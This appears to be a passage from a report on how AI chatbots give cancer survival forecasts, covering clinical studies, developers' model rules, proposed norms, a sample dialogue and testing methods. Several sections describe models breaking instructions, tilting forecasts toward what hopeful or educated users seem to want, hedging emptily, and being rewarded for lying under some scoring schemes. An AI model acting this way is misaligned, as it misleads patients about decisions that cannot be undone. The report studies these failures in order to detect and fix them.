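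Of the three reasons for delaying a survival estimate in glioblastoma, only the danger of giving too much information at once clearly applies to a chatbot. A chatbot can't count on developing a relationship with the user that carries a doctor's responsibilities. It can point out that a test result is still missing, but it may never see the result. If it delays the estimate, the user may not come back for it.

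Whether a chatbot should give a forecast also depends on who is asking. A son who uploads his mother's records could learn something she has asked her doctors not to tell anyone. The chatbot can't verify her wishes, but it can ask whether she knows he is looking and suggest that they talk to her doctor together. A student who asks about a textbook case needs none of this, so it makes sense to ask who the user is only when the answer would change what the chatbot does.

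An oncologist who habitually rounds a prognosis of eight months up to a year misleads her patients, and her colleagues may never notice. A model with the same habit would mislead far more people, but its developer could detect the pattern and correct it for every user in one update.

For *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* (2025), Postill, Dent and colleagues interviewed 18 residents in Canada about an imaginary AI tool that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left. The residents liked the idea of an expert estimate, since family doctors see too many diseases to know the outlook for each. But all of them wanted patients to direct the tool's use, and one said it "has to be the patient's choice". Another feared that knowing the date would spoil the patient's remaining time with family.

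The residents also described what they learn from seeing a patient, such as frailty, weight and how hard the person is working to breathe. Some valued the long relationship in which a family doctor learns a patient's expectations and wishes. A chatbot can ask about breathlessness, but a person who plays down her symptoms to her family may do the same with a chatbot.

Some residents were drawn to the certainty the imaginary tool offered. One thought a "deadline" would help the doctor, patient and family agree on what to prepare for. No real tool can predict the week of someone's death with certainty, and a family that planned around such a prediction could miss the chance to say goodbye. Postill and colleagues recommend predicting a range instead of an exact number of weeks, and prompting the doctor to ask whether the patient wants to hear it. They also suggest that models predict things patients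 may care about more, such as pain or a treatment's effect on daily life.

A chatbot may be better suited to asking about a patient's wishes than to giving a prognosis. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) tested a voice chatbot with 55 older patients in an emergency department. It ran on a small open model fine-tuned on 500 synthetic conversations. In about five minutes, it asked patients what a good day looked like, how they understood their medical problems, what mattered most in their future care, whether they had discussed that care with those closest to them, and what would be most important if time became short.

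The researchers instructed the chatbot not to make any statement about prognosis, diagnosis or treatment, and to refer medical questions to clinicians. Research staff stayed in the room, and a doctor trained in these conversations was available if a patient became distressed. Forty-nine patients completed the conversation, and 52 rated the chatbot completely respectful. Patients rated how well they felt heard and understood on a five-point scale, giving the chatbot an average of 4.25 and their main doctors 4.49. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could have missed a real difference.

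The chatbot once made up a diagnostic statement, against its instructions, and it got stuck repeating a question in two conversations. Rahman and colleagues traced these failures to a fault in how the software stored the conversation, and saw no more technical failures after they fixed it. Some early patients cried, and the chatbot told them "I completely understand", a phrase that clinicians learn to avoid because they haven't had the patient's experience.

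The study supports using a chatbot for the early steps of SPIKES, with staff nearby. It can't show whether patients would cope with a chatbot's forecast, because the chatbot was not supposed to give one. Thirty-five of the 55 patients qualified because of their age rather than serious illness. None of the five questions covered how much a patient wanted to know, which a chatbot would need to find out before giving a forecast.

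### What developers tell their models

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. The 27 October 2025 version tells models to express uncertainty in ordinary language and to avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless a user or developer asks for them (OpenAI, 2025). The same section tells them to express uncertainty more explicitly when a wrong answer could cause serious harm.

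A model can follow both rules by writing, "I'm very unsure about this, and you shouldn't base a decision on it." But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models choose such words badly, so a patient may learn more from a number. The rule against percentages concerns the model's uncertainty about its own answer, not facts about patients such as "About half of patients die within eight months." For quantities that the model is unsure of, the Spec recommends round numbers and ranges. A model that applies the rule too widely might replace a useful survival figure with "it's hard to say".

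The 2025 Spec also had a section headed "Be rationally optimistic". Under this section, the assistant should be "generally hopeful and positive" but shouldn't sugar-coat things or feel obliged to put a cheerful spin on them. In OpenAI's example of a violation, the assistant tells a user who struggles to draw faces that he is probably better than he thinks. In the compliant answer, it acknowledges that faces are hard and suggests exercises.

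A rule to be "generally hopeful" works for drawing, where practice helps. For a woman with incurable cancer, a model could follow the rule by helping her plan a good week, or it could stretch "generally hopeful" to cover her chances of survival. The text supports the first reading, but a safer rule would limit optimism to what the person can do and explicitly exclude the prognosis from it.

OpenAI's rules on honesty were stricter. They prohibited white lies and withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. In one example, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The Spec forbids the model from assuring him that she will. In the approved answer, the model explains that it can't predict her response and offers to discuss how people rebuild trust. That is reasonable because there are no useful statistics on whether she will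 forgive him, but the same answer to a question about cancer survival would withhold figures that exist.

These honesty rules were defaults that an explicit instruction could override. A developer could therefore instruct the model to mislead users, although OpenAI warned that this might break its separate usage policies. The rule against sycophancy, also a default, required the model to give the same facts however the user phrased the question.

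The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the example of someone with a difficult diagnosis who may want to explore it without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed. It suggests that Claude gently find out what the person wants to know. It also rules out white lies.

OpenAI has since changed its rules several times. In August 2026 it added a section on being clear about what the model can and can't do, according to its *Model Release Notes*. On 29 October 2026 it published a larger revision, which its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as a reorganisation around five values. Honesty and transparency still include being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

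It is less clear whether the more specific rules survived. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that "Love humanity" and "Be curious" no longer had their own sections. "Be rationally optimistic" was in the same 2025 chapter on style, so it may have gone too, though this is unconfirmed. OpenAI kept honesty as a value but could have dropped the default against percentages, which was in the chapter on honesty, or the instruction about high stakes.

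Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the new version that applies directly to hopeful answers. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person really wants. OpenAI wants the model to raise relevant information and overlooked consequences instead, and leave the decision to the user. As KIberblick points out, the company acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully behave this way.

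### Six proposed norms

Clinical practice, the evidence on hopeful answers, and the developers' rules suggest six norms for a model that gives forecasts. Nobody has tested these proposed norms as a set, and each faces a serious objection.

An AI should change a prognosis only in response to medical facts, not because of the patient's hopes, fears, pleas or confidence. Attitude can sometimes be evidence, however. A woman who insists that she will beat the disease may say so because she feels strong and walks three miles a day, and fitter patients tend to live longer. Her repeated objections may also be the only sign that the AI has misread her records. It should therefore ask about her fitness and check the records again. If it then changes the forecast, it should tell her which fact led to the change, and if it can't name one, it should leave the forecast as it was.

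People should choose how much they hear and when. The model can give the general outlook first, then a range in numbers if the person wants it. But a chatbot that keeps checking what someone wants may seem to be stalling. A woman who types "How long do I have?" has already given the invitation that clinicians seek under the SPIKES protocol, and another question could make her more anxious. The model should therefore answer a direct question directly and offer a choice about the details. It should ask first when the request is ambiguous, for example when someone pastes in a scan report and writes only "What does this mean?" If that person wants to wait, the model can stop there without suggesting that the news is good.

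A model should never state or imply a falsehood. It should not select true facts to mislead, or stay silent when a reader will take the silence for good news. Even so, readers can draw false conclusions from careful answers. Many of the relatives in San Francisco took a 5 per cent chance of survival to mean a much higher one. If the model had to prevent every misunderstanding, it would add so many warnings that readers would struggle to find the median. A workable standard is to judge an answer by what a reasonable reader in the user's position would conclude from it. The model can also ask the user to put the forecast in their own words, and correct any mistakes. If the user explicitly asks for a comforting lie, the model can comfort them without lying.

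A model should raise a patient's prognosis when a decision depends on it, even if she hasn't asked. A patient who wants help postponing a family visit for a year may not realise that she could lose the chance to make it. This norm conflicts with letting people choose what they hear, and the conflict can't be fully removed, because a patient who has declined a forecast will probably guess the reason if the model warns her not to wait. Nearly every plan also depends on being alive, so a model that applied the norm too literally would bring up death even when she asked about trivial decisions. It should speak up only if the decision is hard to reverse and a realistic forecast could change it. Even then, it can begin by telling her that the choice depends on how her illness is likely to progress, and ask whether she wants to discuss that. The model should leave the decision to her once she understands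 what is at stake.

Models should support hopes that the facts allow. According to Fortunato and colleagues, some patients with brain cancer lost hope after doctors told them outright that there was none. The doctors could have been accurate about survival and still helped these patients hope for time at home or a dignified death. But this norm might let optimism bias back in, because almost any outcome is possible and a model that learns to support hope could dwell on a 1 per cent chance until it seemed likely. The model should therefore give the chance whenever it encourages a hope that depends on survival, unless the person has declined to hear it, and should help her plan for the other outcome. It also shouldn't bring up remarkable recoveries to steer her towards a treatment.

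Finally, a model should point to people who can help, such as an oncologist who has the full records, a palliative care team, a friend, or a crisis line if the person may be in danger. OpenAI already has a rule of this kind. Its release notes describe a section from October 2025 on supporting users' ties to the wider world. A sceptic will object that chatbots say "ask your doctor" to avoid difficult questions, and that this is useless to someone who has no doctor or whose doctor also avoids the subject. The model should therefore answer the question first, then make a specific referral. It could suggest asking the oncologist, "What are the best, typical and worst cases for someone like me?" If the doctor won't answer, the model can explain how to request a second opinion or a palliative care appointment.

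### A worked exchange

Suppose a woman has a cancer with a median survival of eight months, and that of 100 patients like her, 10 die within two months, 50 within eight months, 75 within sixteen months, 80 within two years and 90 within five years. She uploads her scan report to an AI, says it is hers and that she starts chemotherapy next week, and asks how long she has.

She has asked directly and identified herself, so the model doesn't need to ask whether she wants to know. It could answer, "I'm sorry. This is serious. About half of people with this cancer at this stage die within eight months, even with treatment, and half live longer. About one in ten dies within two months, and about one in ten is alive after five years. I can't tell where you will fall in that range, and I don't know how well you are day to day, which could change these figures. Would you like to talk about that, or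 stop here for now?"

The answer gives the median first because it describes the usual course better than either extreme, then gives both extremes equal weight. It also includes a note about a missing fact that could change the forecast, and leaves her free to stop.

As in the earlier conversation, she brings up the neighbour who is still gardening six years after the same diagnosis. The model can welcome the story without changing the estimate: "I'm glad your neighbour is doing so well. People like your neighbour are the one in ten I mentioned, so the figures already include them. The forecast for you is the same." When she adds that her family thinks doctors always give the worst case, the model can offer to explain where the figures came from and how old they are. It shouldn't agree that the figures are probably too gloomy unless it has found evidence for that.

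Then she mentions that she still works full time and climbs the stairs without stopping, which is new medical information. The model should tell her that people this active often live longer than the average for their group, so her outlook may be somewhat better than the first figures. It should add that it can't reliably turn this into a number of months, but that her oncologist may be able to.

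She tells the model she wants to see her grandson start school in two years. She has been meaning to record some stories for him but has decided to wait until treatment is over. Whether waiting is wise depends on the forecast, and she may not get another chance. The model could write, "About one in five people in this group is alive after two years. Being fit may improve your chances, but it's still more likely than not that you won't be there when he starts school. You can hope to be there and still record the stories this week, while you feel well."

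She asks the model to just tell her that she will make it. It can reply, "I can't promise that, because it might not be true. I can see how much he means to you. Is anyone with you tonight?" She answers that her husband is asleep and doesn't know how bad the report is. The model offers to help her work out how to tell him in the morning. It also suggests asking the oncologist for the best, typical and worst cases, and for a referral to palliative care, which can begin alongside chemotherapy. If she mentions wanting to end her life, her safety comes before any discussion of the prognosis.

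The exchange gives her the information she asked for, without any promise that might later have to be taken back. She may still not believe the figures or feel better, and she may close the window and remember only the one in ten.

### Lawsuits and start-ups

Most of these norms also apply to other forecasts, though their importance varies. In a lawsuit, it matters just as much that the forecast does not depend on who asks. If a model gives a dismissed employee a 30 per cent chance of winning, it should give her employer a 70 per cent chance when he describes the same evidence, assuming the case can only be won or lost. New documents from the employee may change the estimate, but her anger should not affect it.

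The duty to speak up is stronger when someone has to accept or reject an offer. Suppose the employee could settle for $40,000. In court she would win either $100,000 or nothing, and would pay $15,000 in costs either way. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, going to court is worth $15,000 on average, well below the offer. If the model's optimistic estimate were 70 per cent, court would seem worth $55,000, and she might turn down the settlement. She could still choose court to get a public judgment, but she should know what that choice is likely to cost.

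Letting people control how much they hear matters less with business plans. Few founders need protection from the news that most companies like theirs fail, and a founder who asks for an assessment of a plan is usually asking for the odds. The model can give the odds without first checking whether the founder wants them, and it should state how it defines success.

A founder has more power over the outcome than a patient with incurable cancer, so "rational optimism" suits a start-up better. The model can help her find customers or test a cheaper product, and she may reasonably pursue a 10 per cent chance of success if she can afford to lose. One objection to a fixed forecast is also stronger in business, because a founder's confidence can attract investors and staff and so improve the odds. But she can be enthusiastic in public and still want an accurate private estimate before she remortgages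 her house. The ban on falsehoods also protects investors if she asks the model to write her pitch.

The people who can help are different too. A lawyer can check deadlines and local law that the model may have missed, and an accountant can work out how long the money will last. The founder's partner, whose home is also at risk, should hear the forecast before they sign the loan.

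## How to test and correct a model's answers

A developer who knows only that a patient is too hopeful can't tell whether to fix the model's forecast, its wording or the way she understood it. Splitting the error into parts solves this:

belief − truth = (neutral forecast − truth) + (forecast as told − neutral forecast) + (belief − forecast as told)

The neutral forecast is the model's estimate when someone with no stake in the answer gives it the medical facts. The survival rate of similar patients stands in for the truth, since nobody can observe one person's true chance of survival.

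Suppose 30 per cent of patients with a certain illness survive for a year. A model that reads a plain summary of one such case estimates the chance of surviving a year at 32 per cent. When a hopeful patient whose case has the same facts asks, the model tells him 45 per cent, and afterwards he believes his chance is 60 per cent.

| Part | Calculation | Size | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | 32 − 30 | +2 points | Compare neutral forecasts with recorded outcomes |
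| Telling shift | 45 − 32 | +13 points | Present the same facts as a neutral, a hopeful and a frightened user |
| Reader shift | 60 − 45 | +15 points | Ask readers what they believe after the answer |
| Total | 60 − 30 | +30 points | |

If the developer gave this model perfect survival data and changed nothing else, the patient would still be 28 points too hopeful. The parts of the error can also cancel out. When the true figure is 30 per cent and a model forecasts 20 but tells the patient 30, a patient who believes it has the right figure by luck, while a medical student who asked the same model would hear 20.

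### Recorded outcomes

Measuring the forecast error takes many patients. If the true survival rate is 30 per cent, a tester needs about 2,000 patients to estimate it to within 2 percentage points. The patients' records should also be private or recent, so that the model can't have memorised them.

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues removed groups of facts from descriptions of lung cancer patients to see which ones GPT-5.6-Sol relied on. In the public dataset, the model's typical error was 2.35 years with every fact and 2.39 years with only the facts about the state of the disease, such as its stage and whether it had progressed. A tester can therefore learn a good deal from short descriptions like those a patient might type.

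They also ran the public cases three times. The estimates for the same patient typically varied by 0.23 years, or about 12 weeks. If a hopeful user gets a figure three months longer than a neutral user does, the gap could be due to chance, so testers should repeat each version of a question many times.

### The same facts from different users

To measure how much a model's forecast changes with the person asking, a tester writes the same case in several voices. A student asks about it neutrally, one patient is sure she will recover, another is frightened, and a third is convinced he is dying. The medical facts stay the same, so the forecast should too. The despairing patient helps testers tell sycophancy from optimism bias, since only sycophancy would lower his predicted chance of survival.

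Keeping the facts the same when rewording a case is difficult. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with programs that rewrote medical cases to make the models change their answers. Rewriting the patient's words in an angry, anxious, optimistic or other emotional tone changed about 24 per cent of answers. In one case, a 54-year-old man reported that he had "suddenly developed a headache", and DeepSeek-V3 recommended a CT or MRI scan. When his words were rewritten in a cheerful tone, it recommended no further tests.

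However, the rewrite had also dropped the word "suddenly". A sudden onset is one of the main reasons to worry about a headache, and the model's explanation for its new answer cited the lack of one. We can't tell whether the cheerful tone or the missing word changed the answer. The attacking program also picked whichever tone seemed most likely to change the answer, so the 24 per cent figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary patient's mood would change it.

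In one of the study's examples, a 63-year-old has pancreatic cancer that has spread, with a median life expectancy of four to five months. New scans show that the cancer is growing fast, but the patient feels upbeat and talks about "beating this by Christmas". Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between disclosing the full prognosis that day and withholding some details to maintain hope. It chose to withhold some details. Its stated reasons were that the full news could be harmful and that a gradual approach was more compassionate. When the researchers' program changed "patient" to "well-educated (PhD) patient", the model chose full disclosure, on the grounds that withholding the news would undermine the patient's autonomy.

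Both choices have defenders, but a doctorate doesn't show how much someone wants to know, and a patient who left school at 16 has the same claim to autonomy. If a chatbot used education to judge how much patients wanted to know, less educated people would get the softer answer.

This single example can't show how common the pattern is. The program searched for a change that would flip the model's answer, and Pan and colleagues published this case because the search succeeded. The model was advising a clinician, and neither of its two options was to suggest asking the patient what they wanted to hear. A fair test would fix the descriptions in advance, add asking the patient as a third option, and count how often the answer switched in each direction.

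A model could pass the paired-user test by never changing its forecast, so testers also need cases in which the facts change. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence of good or bad background to their scenarios, for example that a startup's founder had ten years of experience in the industry. Good background raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points and bad background lowered them by 7 to 10, which is reasonable because experience is relevant. But when they made the evidence progressively stronger in a separate test, five models moved their estimates in the wrong direction in 27 to 47 per cent of cases.

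### What readers believe

Testers can measure the reader shift only by questioning readers. They could randomly assign people to read different versions of an answer, then ask three questions: "How many of 100 patients like this will be alive in a year?", "What chance did the answer give?" and "What do you think the chance is for this patient?" The second question would distinguish people who misread the forecast from people who understood it but disagreed. Asking for an estimate before people read the answer as well would show whether reading it changed their estimate.

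*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) similarly defines a model as calibrated for a reader if its text enables that reader to make calibrated forecasts. An answer full of true statements can still fail this standard if it leads the reader to make poorly calibrated forecasts.

The test also works when an answer contains no number. If the model writes "there is real reason for hope", a panel of people with no stake in the outcome can say what chance they think the phrase describes. Their estimate is the "forecast as told", and the gap between it and a patient's estimate is the reader shift.

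Testers shouldn't give seriously ill people misleading answers to see what those people come to believe. They can start with volunteers who read about an imaginary patient, then try several honest wordings with real patients and compare the results, with a clinician available.

Ratings of empathy or satisfaction are easier to collect, but they can't replace this test. In the experiment with videos of doctors, patients rated the doctor with the better news as more compassionate, although both showed the same empathy. Suppose one answer leaves readers believing the figure is 33 per cent and scores 3.9 out of 5 for empathy, while another leaves them believing it is 60 per cent and scores 4.5. A developer who looked only at the ratings would choose the answer that misleads people by 30 points. Empathy still deserves its own score, because a cold answer can hurt a reader who understands it perfectly.

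### What medical benchmarks score

The best-known test of health chatbots is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and scoring criteria written by doctors. Each criterion adds or subtracts points according to whether the answer meets it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). An answer might gain points for sending someone to emergency care or lose points for naming a diagnosis too early.

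HealthBench includes few questions about prognosis. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to sort the questions in six health benchmarks by what the user wanted. GPT-5.2 put 44 of HealthBench's 3,692 consumer questions (1.2 per cent) in a category for risk and prognosis. Across all six benchmarks, it put 266 of 18,707 questions in that category, and 212 of those came from one collection of posts to a medical forum. The counts are approximate, because a second model agreed with GPT-5.2 on these detailed categories only 73 per cent of the time in HealthBench. Only 17 of the HealthBench questions included text copied from a medical record, such as a scan report a patient might paste in.

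One HealthBench conversation closely matches the subject of this report. Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) reprint it in *PanCanBench* as the only one they found that directly concerns pancreatic cancer. A patient with a terminal diagnosis asks, "How much time do I have left?" In a prewritten reply, the assistant explains that life expectancy varies widely and that the doctor can best answer. The patient then writes about being scared. HealthBench grades the model's next reply, so a model could respond well to the fear without estimating survival.

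Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark from 282 questions that patients and families had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Cancer doctors in specialist training wrote 3,130 criteria for grading the answers. None of the question categories is prognosis, although some questions, such as whether to stop treatment, depend on it. The 22 models scored between 46.5 and 82.3 per cent, but these scores mostly measure completeness. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, yet it made factual errors more often than the company's other models. Claude models lost points mainly because their answers were short. A developer who trained a model to raise such a score could end up with long answers in which the median survival is hard to find.

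Some newer benchmarks rely on doctors' judgement in other ways. *LiveMedBench* (2026) turns doctors' replies into scoring criteria, so if a doctor's reply was too hopeful, a model could earn points by repeating it. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (October 2026) uses criteria written by specialists in a cancer of the upper throat. Its main score measures whether the model's clinical judgement or treatment plan was appropriate.

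None of these benchmarks seems to compare a stated chance of survival with what happened to patients. Their scores also don't distinguish answers that are too hopeful from answers that are too bleak, and neither do the lung cancer ratings of five chatbots. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell patients how long they are likely to live.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards the true probability

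A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast based on the outcome. It is proper if a forecaster gets the lowest average penalty by stating the probability she believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where survival counts as 1 and death as 0.

If a model forecasts 45 per cent survival for the illness with 30 per cent survival, its penalty is 0.55², or about 0.30, for each patient who lives and 0.45², or about 0.20, for each who dies. Because 30 in 100 live and 70 die, the average penalty is 0.2325. The table compares this with the penalties for other forecasts, and with a simpler rule that doesn't square the difference.

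| Stated chance of survival | Average squared error | Average unsquared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3000 | 0.30 |
| 15% | 0.2325 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.2100 | 0.42 |
| 45% | 0.2325 | 0.48 |
| 60% | 0.3000 | 0.54 |

The squared error is lowest at the true figure. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, then:

average penalty = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), because it comes from the uncertainty of the illness. The second term is zero only when q equals p. The unsquared rule rewards a model for telling all these patients that they will certainly die, though it looks just as sensible.

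A proper scoring rule also gives a better score to a model that distinguishes between patients with different chances. Suppose half of this group are fit and have a 50 per cent chance, while the rest are frail and have a 10 per cent chance. A model that gives everyone 30 per cent has an average Brier score of 0.21, while one that gives each half the correct figure averages 0.17, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors.

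### Comparing the remedies

The correction with the clearest evidence is giving the model the base rate, meaning the survival rate of similar patients. In OptimismBench, the models' optimistic skew vanished when the scenarios stated the odds. But those models only had to repeat a number. In practice, someone has to decide which patients are similar, and a model that repeats whatever rate it is given will also repeat a wrong one.

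A model could look up survival data itself, but access to sources doesn't guarantee a better answer. Zhao and colleagues tested two models with and without web search on questions whose criteria asked for references. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 66.8 per cent without search and 63.9 per cent with it, while GPT-5 averaged 73.8 per cent without search and 72.8 per cent with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. When they used search, the models sometimes left out correct information they had included without it. Gemini found the kind of source the criteria required 56 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for GPT-5. Both models are now old, and the test covered general questions about pancreatic cancer rather than survival tables. A search tool limited to good cancer registries might do better.

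Warning a model about optimism is easy but has little effect. In OptimismBench, a warning lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by only 3.6 points. A warning is also appropriate only when the model's forecasts are too optimistic. GPT-5.6-Sol already underestimated long-term survival, so the same warning could make those forecasts worse.

Rewarding calibrated probabilities during training is more promising, partly because models seem to contain information about their uncertainty that their answers leave out. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from American medical exams. The models' stated confidence was nearly always at least 80 per cent, whether their answers were right or wrong. The internal probability of the chosen answer was much more informative.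 For GPT-4o, it separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.87, compared with about 0.7 for stated confidence and 0.5 for guessing. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and confidence in an exam answer differs from a patient's chance of survival. Still, the result suggests that training could make stated probabilities more accurate without first improving the models' underlying knowledge.

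*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* applies proper scoring rules to the forecasts readers make, which would also target the shift between the figure a model states and the figure readers believe. In medicine, this could reward a model for lying. If patients typically add 15 points to whatever they hear, a model that estimates 30 per cent could earn the best score by telling them 15, because they would then believe 30. Developers should therefore require the stated figure to match the neutral forecast, and reward the model only for wording that helps people believe that figure.

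There are strong arguments for training models on outcomes, but little direct evidence. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, compared the training data of about 20 general medical models. The large language models had learned from publications, guidelines and sometimes patient records. Only small models built from sequences of events in health records had learned from treatments paired with what later happened to the patients. Kaul and Khurshid point out that doctors learn by watching such outcomes during training, and want language models to do the same.

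The Chicago doctors had watched many patients die and still forecast badly, so exposure to outcomes may not be enough unless someone scores each forecast. The survival forests in the study by Zambrano Chaves and colleagues learned from scored outcomes, and they ranked patients better than GPT-5.6-Sol did for every cancer. But outcome data also introduce errors. Old records don't reflect newer treatments, and deaths that followed the withdrawal of life support can make a pessimistic forecast look right.

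Base rates, survival data and training on outcomes mainly reduce the forecast error, which was only 2 of the 30 points in the example. A developer could reduce the telling shift by having the model estimate survival from a neutral summary before it sees the patient's hopes or fears, then keep to that estimate unless the medical facts change. Nobody seems to have published a test of this design.

### Overcorrection

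Training a model to stop giving false hope may make it too pessimistic. Suppose it estimated patients' chance of a good outcome at 45 per cent when the true chance was 30 per cent, and after retraining it estimates 15 per cent. Its Brier score is 0.2325 both times, but its signed error has changed from +15 to −15 percentage points.

Errors that make a prognosis seem worse than it is can be fatal. Zhao and colleagues report that a small Llama model described stage III pancreatic cancer as having spread to distant organs, which is true only of stage IV. Some stage III patients can still have treatment that aims at a cure, and a patient who believed the model might forgo that treatment. A test that checks only for false hope would miss this error.

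Testers should report signed errors separately for patients with good and poor outlooks, and for hopeful, frightened and neutral users. Otherwise the errors can cancel out in the average, as they would if a model told both the fit and the frail patients 30 per cent.

Empty hedging is harder to catch, because a model that writes only "everyone is different" has made no forecast to score. If the test skips such answers, the model can improve its results by hedging more often. Testers should therefore count how often the model gives a usable forecast when asked for one, and measure what readers believe when it doesn't. If the actual chance is 30 per cent, and readers put it at 60 per cent before the hedged answer and 59 per cent after it, their signed error is still +29 points.
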